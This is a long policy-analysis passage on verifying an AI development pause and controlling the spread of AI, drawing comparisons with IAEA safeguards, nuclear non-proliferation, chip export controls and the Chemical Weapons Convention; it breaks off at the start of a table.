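The conversion times are cautious because they assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Even so, the detection goal for metal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components almost three weeks before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The IAEA also allows more time for detection in countries where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material exists.

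These goals apply to a state that removes a whole bomb's worth of material at once. Inspectors look for slower theft in the material accounts, using sampling plans that aim for a 90% chance of detection at the "high" level and 20% at the "low" level. The purpose is to deter states through the risk of early detection. The IAEA expects better detection to increase deterrence but calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

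### The response window in an AI pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Gan, tries to quantify that effect for a pause in frontier AI. It models two rival countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader starts six months ahead, and the main danger in the model is that the follower secretly keeps making its AI more capable.

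A follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Much of its earlier progress came from the leader, through published methods, imitation and theft. This diffusion is fast while there is a lot left to copy and slows as the gap closes, until only the follower's own slower research remains. If both kinds of progress ran at steady rates, then:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ**

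Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at that moment, u is about 3.9, and the follower takes twice as long as the original lead to catch up.

Gan chose these values to match estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured the share that comes from diffusion, so the 12-month window is an informed guess.

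### How much monitoring deters cheating

Each country has four possible payoffs. Gan counts survival as worth 1 and strategic control as worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Payoff | Situation | Calculation | Value |
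|---|---|---|---|
| T | The country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R | Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring changes the choice because a country that discovers a breakout in time will restart its own programme. The threat to restart is believable because the country's payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it waits.

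Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. Over a response window of w months, the chance that they discover it is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater then receives R if they succeed and T if they fail, while a country that complies receives C. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

**m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w**

Each country also has to prefer the agreement, including its share of the monitoring bill, to an open race. If a unit of monitoring costs each country η, both will take part only when:

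**m ≤ (C − R)/η**

With a 12-month window and a unit cost of 27, m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or about 0.032, to deter a breach, and at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, for the parties to participate. Values between these limits meet both conditions, so an agreement is possible.

At the lower figure, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would find it within the window only 32% of the time. That is enough to deter cheating because a successful cheater gains only 0.7 over complying, while one who is caught loses 1.5.

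A government might still refuse to rely on these odds. If the rival cheated anyway, through miscalculation or because it valued dominance more than the model assumes, the breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Reaching the IAEA's 90% detection level would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times the most either country would pay for. That maximum would give inspectors about a 49% chance of finding a breakout in time. In this example, the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter a rival that weighs the risks as the model assumes, but they couldn't be confident of catching one that cheats anyway.

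### Why the window shrinks

The IAEA's glossary gives the same conversion times for plutonium and uranium in its 2001 and 2022 editions, so safeguards inspectors can keep much the same timetable for decades. In Gan's model of AI, the time available to detect a breach shrinks even when both countries obey the agreement.

This happens because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with.

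| Months into the pause | Time for a cheater to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed | Possible at a maximum of 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two conditions meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost each country more than the agreement is worth to it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, there is no agreement even at the start.

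A treaty that kept the same detection deadline throughout would fail in the same way. Under a one-year deadline, inspectors could take ten months to detect a breakout and still meet the standard. That would be soon enough early in the pause, but if the breakout began in month 12, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before inspectors detected it. Negotiators would have to tighten the deadline on a schedule or plan an earlier restart.

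The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which matches Gan's assumption. But developers can also enlarge training runs by devoting more of their existing chips to each one, so installed compute may not have grown at the same rate.

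The window must also cover the time needed to respond. If restarting a paused programme takes one month, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, the limit falls to month 10.9. Governments could prepare before a pause by deciding who has authority to order a restart and what evidence would justify it.

Breaches must be detected sooner when rivals are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries' models were equally capable, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately, so monitoring could help only if a small lead were not decisive. If a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals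 would last until month 12.4. If it took only six months, the agreement could not start at the baseline cost.

Protection against theft and copying would give inspectors more time, because halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The treaty would be more attractive to keep if it also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verified it. Gan estimates that cooperation would then last to month 25.5, assuming the extra inspection costs little.

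### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

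Five years is far longer than 18.9 months. Gan's figure of 31.8 months for half-cost monitoring is less directly comparable, because it comes from a pause that lasts only 36 months. Near the end of that pause, the leader will restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Solving Gan's catch-up equation for a 60-month pause moves the half-cost limit to about month 37. Covering the full five years would require monitoring to cost about a sixth of the baseline. These two figures are this reference's own calculations and use Gan's starting conditions, which describe less capable AI than Plan A would pause.

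Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for leaving "dry tinder", a growing stock of chips that a government could turn to capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. Davidson's concern is sudden breakout and Gan's clock concerns secret breakout, but both problems arise because compute grows while capabilities stand still. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, discusses a version that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms. In Gan's model, freezing compute would stop the clock, because a cheater in the fifth year would have no more chips than a cheater in the first.

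The same author argues that letting monitored compute grow keeps the legitimate programmes well ahead of any hidden one, because algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not. This argument is good when a project runs only on hidden chips, since it would have trouble growing if inspectors controlled new supply. It is weaker when a government secretly misuses its declared data centres, because their capacity keeps increasing.

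A comment on the post quotes the plan's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research moves at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. A hidden project near the top of the plan's range might therefore be large enough to matter, at least early in a pause.

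The AI Futures Project also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage a sudden breakout. Each country's newest computers would be placed where the other could destroy them if the agreement broke down. That would reduce what a cheater could gain, but it would not help inspectors find a secret project sooner.

### The same calculation for an economic race

Gan's baseline assumes that countries save money by pausing AI development, as they do by not building missiles. The following calculation is this reference's own and changes only that assumption. Suppose revenue from better models reduces the net cost of development from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as the cost of pausing. The payoff from a successful breakout, T, then rises to 3.8, and the payoff from a race, R, rises to 1.6, while C stays at 2.5.

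| | Gan's baseline | With revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating, C − R | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of timely detection needed | 32% | 59% |
| Least monitoring that deters cheating | 0.032 | 0.074 |
| Most monitoring each country will pay for | 0.056 | 0.033 |

The agreement now fails from the first day, because deterrence needs more than twice as much monitoring as either country will pay for. For it to hold at the start, either the response window would have to lengthen from 12 months to about 27, or the unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 12. Halving the unit cost to 13.5, which made the agreement last until month 31.8 in Gan's baseline, would not be quite enough.

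Revenue adds 0.6 to the value of both a successful breakout and a failed one, so the difference between them stays the same. But it makes the pause less valuable compared with a race, which affects both conditions. Each country has less to lose if inspectors catch it cheating, and less reason to pay for inspectors. If development earned a net profit of 0.7, C and R would be equal, and even free monitoring could not make the pause worth more than a race. The restraint inequality would also start to favour racing at that point.

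The calculation probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, because a company could keep selling its existing models during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests that a simple pause could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Only the additional revenue from more capable models should count, and this revenue might be modest for the first few months. Over a pause of several years, it could become very large because customers would be giving up several generations of improvement.

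The result also depends on how much a government values its companies' revenue. The calculation assumes that it values their sales as if they were its own money. A government that cared mainly about security would be closer to Gan's baseline, while one that relied on AI companies for growth, or listened closely to their lobbyists, would be closer to the right-hand column. Compensating companies could help at home, but it would move the cost to taxpayers.

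Gan assumes that developing AI costs strictly more than pausing, so equal costs fall just outside the model's assumptions. The formulas still work because the four payoffs stay in the same order. Revenue makes the threat to restart more believable, since a country that discovers a breakout would now get 1.6 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. However, neither country would want to sign the agreement in the first place.

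### How much the assumptions matter

Gan has no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and the chances of catastrophe in the main example are also illustrative. Changing these numbers can change the dates sharply. The part of Gan's model that simulates AI development gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race at full speed, twice the figure in the payoff table. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. In this simulation, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

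When Gan lowers the risk of full-speed development by a single country from 75% to 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth much less. Cooperation at the baseline cost then lasts only until month 0.1. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is much more reliable than any particular date, including month 18.9.

The model also treats a follower overtaking a paused leader as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but a leader that restarts after the full 36-month pause is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Overtaking would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack. If it could not, governments would have more time than the table suggests.

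Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm in its accounting tests to 5% or less, and its staff can investigate a discrepancy before anyone accuses a government. In Gan's game, a finding leads directly to a restart, so a false finding would cause the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. Checking an alarm would use up part of the response window, just as a slow restart would.

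The monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not the harm to security from transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe. The same formula could include some of that harm. At the baseline payoffs, an agreement can start if each unit of monitoring costs no more than about 47. A country that spent 27 per unit on inspectors could accept up to about 20 more per unit in harm from exposed secrets. At that limit, though, the agreement would fail almost as soon as the window began to shrink. In the version with revenue, inspection is too expensive even without including this harm.

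## Non-proliferation: controlling chips, models and knowledge

Keeping a technology from spreading usually takes less inspection than limiting the countries that already have it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than watching what a country does at home. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. A supplier can also act without anyone's consent by refusing to export.

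Non-proliferation could therefore avoid some of the monitoring that makes a pause between rivals so hard to sustain. But it leaves the leading rivals free to race, and its heaviest obligations fall on countries that are barely competing.

### The nuclear bargain and its record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. The nuclear powers promised not to pass on their weapons and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

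A country that promises not to build a bomb can still buy the equipment for one. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful. Exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members write its voluntary guidelines into their own export laws. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-security specialist writing in the magazine Asterisk, calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier" and credits these later controls with making a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build.

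President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today.

| Relation to the treaty | Countries |
|---|---|
| Joined as nuclear powers | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain; France and China only in 1992 |
| Never joined and built weapons | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Joined and ran secret nuclear work | Iraq, Libya, Syria, Romania, Iran (which denies seeking a bomb), North Korea (which left and tested one) |
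| Gave weapons up | South Africa, which built six; Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil |

Robichaud gives the supplier controls only part of the credit. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb through persistence, and a patient government that intends to cheat can get very close to one within the rules, since the treaty permits national enrichment plants. Most governments that could have built a bomb decided it wasn't worth it. Allies under American or Soviet protection had less need of an arsenal of their own, while sanctions and occasional air strikes made it more dangerous to pursue one. Asterisk's account suggests that the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these.

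AI has no comparable norm. Governments that never wanted nuclear weapons want AI for their hospitals, factories and armies. An AI regime would therefore have to rely mainly on controlling supply, which only partly explains the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Governments may also be less willing to trust promises of protection now, because Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons partly in return for security assurances and Russia has since invaded it.

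### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Proposals for AI non-proliferation usually start with chips. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) wants an AI agreement to rest on control over chips, as the nuclear agreement rests on control over highly enriched uranium, though he calls the analogy imperfect.

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but enriching it is slow and difficult | Factories make millions a year |
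| Suppliers | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One Taiwanese company makes about 90% |
| Detectability | Weak radiation; enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can sample | No telltale signal from a single chip; large clusters use conspicuous amounts of power |
| Reuse | A bomb or reactor uses it up, but a stockpile keeps indefinitely | One chip can do a different job every hour, until newer chips make it obsolete |
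| Purpose | Few civilian uses, so a stockpile is suspicious | Mostly civilian uses, so a stockpile proves little |

The United States has more control over the supply of chips than any country ever had over uranium. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the supply chain's value. The United States can even restrict foreign factories on its own, because they rely on American chip-design software.

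Reuse causes suppliers the most trouble, because a chip's buyer can rent it out to others. A country must possess uranium to use it, so a border guard has at least a chance of finding it, whereas a developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and move only data across a border. An exporter can therefore deliver a chip to an approved buyer at the approved address and still not know who will use it.

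Because chips have many uses, finding smuggled ones also reveals less about the buyer's intentions than finding undeclared nuclear material does. Inspectors who found 25 kilograms of undeclared highly enriched uranium would have strong evidence of a weapons programme. If customs officers found a thousand smuggled chips, they would know that somebody had broken an export law, but the buyer might have wanted the chips for a civilian use such as weather forecasting.

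### Why model weights are different

Neither comparison fits the weights of a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second in a little more than two hours.

Nuclear-style accounting would not detect the theft of model weights. A missing kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap between the recorded and measured stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner also cannot get the copy back. South Africa was able to dismantle its six bombs and let inspectors confirm it, but a developer that regretted publishing its weights could delete only its own copy.

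Theft of knowledge did less damage in the nuclear case because knowledge alone was not enough to build a bomb. The basic method stayed secret for only a few years, but every new nuclear state still had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. A model's weights already contain the result of training, the expensive step, so stealing them is closer to stealing a finished weapon than to stealing its blueprint.

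Someone who steals a model's weights still needs a large data centre to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies at once. Chip controls could therefore limit the scale at which a stolen model is used, but they would not stop a small group that needed only one copy.

Training methods are also hard to contain. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software resembles speech, so restrictions on publishing it could conflict with the US Constitution. Employees who change jobs also take much of their knowledge of these methods with them, without copying any files.

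### Chip controls and smuggling

The American controls of October 2022 began a non-proliferation regime for chips, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A later Biden administration rule went much further, covering the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights in every country. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025): close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that were already cut off, and a large middle group. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule in May 2025, before it was due to take effect.

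That rule sorted countries into tiers, as the NPT does, but it did not include a bargain like the NPT's. The US government alone decided each country's tier, and no treaty promised the middle group anything in return.

Some restricted chips have reached China despite the narrower controls. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied this and had never before admitted it publicly. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls but said it could not control how chips move through the supply chain (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

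Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The case shows that the chip controls lack an equivalent of IAEA inspections. A country under IAEA safeguards that refused inspectors access to declared uranium would breach its agreement, and the agency could report it to the Security Council. Nvidia was asking a customer for a favour, and its main sanction was to give up the sale. Both companies also had a commercial interest in continuing to trade.

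Smuggling may not even be the biggest gap. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records. Another route ran through the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Commerce Department issued guidance in June 2026 to close it for future purchases, but existing data centres could keep operating, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*

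None of this proves that the controls have failed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but reports that Chinese firms are using workarounds to narrow the gap. Smugglers have to pay middlemen and do without the manufacturer's support, and companies that rent chips abroad can lose access overnight. Like the nuclear suppliers' rules, the controls appear to make catching up harder and more expensive, but they delay it by months.

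### Open weights, distillation and China's draft controls

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the American frontier by some months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month American lead gives a rough idea of how long a laboratory can keep a capability secret. If an American laboratory withholds a model because of a dangerous ability and an open model matches it six months later, everybody then has that ability. By contrast, the United States held its nuclear monopoly for four years, and more than eighty years after Hiroshima most countries still have no bomb.

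Chinese developers may owe some of their progress to American models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (May 2026). The American complaint is largely about distillation, in which a developer sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The copy is imperfect, but it costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

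Distillation has no nuclear equivalent. A country can buy electricity from its neighbour's reactor for decades without learning how to build one, but a developer can copy some of a model's skill by training another model on its answers. This weakens every proposal to share the benefits of AI through online access instead of handing over weights. A provider can block suspicious accounts and limit the number of questions, but customers can still use the answers they receive for training.

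On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting many of the other technologies would require a licence. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and modifying malicious software on their own.

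The draft has wide exemptions, which AsiaOne reports cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as well as anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would therefore not withdraw anything Chinese firms have already released, but they would give Beijing a way to hold back the next model. Officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Sinica Podcast said in July that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models abroad, while Washington was moving to restrict their entry into the United States.

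Both leading suppliers are thus building export controls, one requirement for a suppliers' group. The nuclear group worked because Washington and Moscow wanted to keep the same things from the same countries. American chip controls, by contrast, are aimed at China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Beijing presents its draft as routine and not directed at any country, but most observers will read it as part of the rivalry. The most promising overlap is concern about self-modifying malware, which neither government would want criminals to have. Each could restrict such systems under its own law, following a common list, without signing a treaty.

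### Proposals that copy the bargain

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes three linked commitments. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and cloud computing.

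Benefit-sharing has to be generous enough to attract members, but a country that leaves should not be able to keep the assets. O'Keefe identifies model weights and chips as the dangerous assets to share. Subsidised access is safer because the supplier can withdraw it, but the recipient will value it less for the same reason.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version "NPT+". A small club of countries would have access to the most advanced AI, under agreed norms for its use, and would compensate everyone else, for example with online access to models. Members would not have to open their laboratories to intrusive inspection, so NPT+ would be easier to start than a verified cap.

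They expect three problems. Excluded countries will resent the cost, while companies in member countries will want to sell to them. Powerful members may overlook violations by their allies. AI, except perhaps for chips, is harder to monitor than nuclear technology. They also observe that success leads to neglect. After the Cold War, for example, a looser arrangement replaced the strict Western committee that had controlled exports to the Soviet bloc.

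Whether NPT+ would be enough depends on how risk changes as AI improves. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little, so both could accept limits. A small group of countries might also accept limits on AI if developers learn to make some class of systems reliably safe and more advanced systems offer only modest gains. But if each advance makes the next risky step more tempting, fewer countries would take the risk under NPT+, but the risk would remain. Restricting a country's computing power without cutting it off can also backfire, because the country may skimp on safety to keep up.

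In a third proposal, the laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this exchange in a race where some discoveries harm everyone.

An example with invented numbers shows why sharing can work when payment does not. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and competing costs the laggard 20. If the laggard is six months behind, it has a 30% chance of winning, so racing is worth 30 − 20 = 10. If it is eighteen months behind, its chance falls to 10%, and racing is worth 10 − 20 = −10.

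The leader might offer the laggard 15 to stay out of the race. If the leader paid it all at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be eighteen months ahead and have no more reason to pay, so a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader instead shares its discoveries, the laggard stays only six months behind. Racing is then still worth 10 to the laggard, so the leader knows that the laggard will start racing again if the sharing stops.

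The bargain does not require perfect monitoring, but it does depend on the gap between the leader and the laggard. When the prize is large, a race is avoidable only if that gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that has nearly caught up may prefer to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead may see no need for a deal.

| Proposal | What the leaders give | What the leaders get | What the others give | What the others get |
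|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Civilian technology, talks on disarmament | Few new nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons, freedom from inspection | Civilian technology, more confidence in their neighbours |
| Chips for Peace | Shared benefits, safety rules at home | Common rules that outsiders cannot undercut | Freedom to develop high-risk AI | Chips, AI services or cash |
| NPT+ | Compensation, limits on use | A small club at the frontier | Their own frontier AI | Access to AI services |
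| Sharing discoveries | Some research results | No rival in the most dangerous research | That line of research | Tested discoveries, the option to resume |

American policy currently conflicts with the sharing model. Chip controls aim to widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, and a wider gap gives the leader less reason to honour a bargain. The model also assumes that the leader can share some discoveries without helping others make forbidden ones. Reactor technology met that condition only partly, since some weapons programmes benefited from Atoms for Peace. AI is unlikely to meet it any better, because a more efficient way to train a medical assistant would probably work for a hacking system too. Methods for testing and controlling models seem the safest to share.

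### The cost of denying a general-purpose technology

A country can forgo nuclear weapons and still grow rich. It can also manage without nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and can be replaced by other fuels. But suppose full use of AI would add one percentage point a year to economic growth. After ten years, the annual output of a country without it would be about a tenth lower than it could have been, a loss that few aid programmes would make up.

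A country loses much less if it can rent what it may not own. CNAS (2025) recommends offering other countries useful AI applications so that fewer of them want their own frontier computing. But renting creates dependence, and suppliers have exploited dependence before, most recently when China cut off rare-earth exports during the 2025 trade war. CNAS also wants the offer to make the United States the preferred AI partner, so the policy would win customers for American companies as well as limit proliferation.

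That overlap makes non-proliferation look like market protection, and sometimes it would be. A ban on publishing powerful weights would protect companies that sell access to their models from free competitors. Chip controls, by contrast, reduce Nvidia's sales, and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang at the hearing of putting profit ahead of national security. Commercial pressure will therefore tend to tighten controls on open models and loosen those on chips, regardless of the risks of each.

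The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows how a rival can distrust a proposal from the country in the lead. An American committee had concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security" against national bomb programmes, so it proposed that an international authority own every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the raw materials. The version that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme first. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

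Better terms might not have saved it. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The American monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. A 1949 American intelligence report estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

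Chips for Peace would face the same suspicion in Beijing. The United States and its democratic allies would form its core, and O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. China has also been denied advanced chips since 2022 without receiving any of the benefits. An offer made now would have to lift some of those restrictions before it looked like an exchange.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects non-proliferation as a model for AI altogether. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no such input because smugglers move chips, Chinese firms will learn to make better ones, and more efficient methods reduce the number needed. AI also differs, it argues, because it is useful for almost everything and its strategic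 value rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. The article prefers standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

Huang's testimony supports the point about smuggling. But export controls that some smugglers evade can still be worth having if a delay of a few months matters, and AI Frontiers itself accepts that the controls gain time. Its alternative also has a gap. Aviation standards work because a country can turn away an unsafe airline, but it can't protect a hospital in a similar way from a foreign criminal running a downloaded model.

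Critics also blame the controls for blocking cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China have impeded an international framework for AI safety. The controls have surely made such a framework harder to negotiate, but the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel on advanced AI in September 2026, while the chip controls were still in force.

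### Controls on the most dangerous capabilities

A narrower regime would avoid much of the economic objection. O'Keefe would exempt any model that lacks capabilities contributing to large-scale risks. Developers would test models before release, and only models that failed would face restrictions on their weights or use. AI for translation, tutoring and most programming would still be traded freely, so poor countries would lose little growth and incumbents would gain little protection from competition.

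Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was roughly this kind of control, and it did not need to be permanent to be useful. If open models follow in six months, the restriction allows six months for repairs. A regime designed to delay access can therefore succeed even where permanent denial would fail.

Narrow control is harder when the dangerous ability is part of a general model. A developer can add refusals and filters to a model it serves online, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Controlling the dangerous ability therefore means controlling all the weights, which also restricts the model's harmless uses. The number of restricted models would also grow as ordinary commercial systems became as capable, unless regulators lifted restrictions on older ones once defences had improved.

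Some dangerous abilities don't need a frontier model. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, used an AI system to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours, some of them known nerve agents. Neither a chip embargo nor a threshold on training compute would have stopped them. But to turn a candidate molecule into a weapon, someone still has to obtain the ingredients and make it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a biosecurity organisation that proposes to screen orders for synthetic DNA for the same reason. Unlike model weights, DNA and precursor chemicals come in shipments that a supplier can refuse to send.

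## The chemical weapons model: banning purposes and inspecting private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers many of the precursor chemicals that a supplier can refuse to ship. It may be a closer precedent for AI than any nuclear agreement, because it regulates a large and profitable civilian industry whose ordinary products can become weapons. Standfield (2021) notes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* that even pesticides and ballpoint ink can help someone make chemical weapons. Standfield recommends the convention as a model for outer space, where private companies also develop technology with military uses.

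### A ban on purposes

The first modern ban on gas, agreed at The Hague in 1899, was easy to evade because it covered only projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 the German army got around it by releasing chlorine from cylinders in its own trenches, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*.

The 1993 convention closes that kind of gap with the general purpose criterion, which bans toxic chemicals by intended purpose, not only by name. Under the OPCW's published definition, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control.

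The ban therefore allows chlorine for treating water but not for use in a bomb, and it already covers poisons that haven't been invented yet. The wording on type and quantity matters because inspectors can't observe intentions, but they can see when a laboratory that claims to do medical research has enough of a chemical to fill artillery shells.

### Schedules and inspections

The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which tell inspectors where to look. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, as Kelle (2023), in *The CWC at 25*, emphasises. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment could also make dangerous ones. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) sets out the rules for each:

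| Category | Examples | Annual amount above which inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
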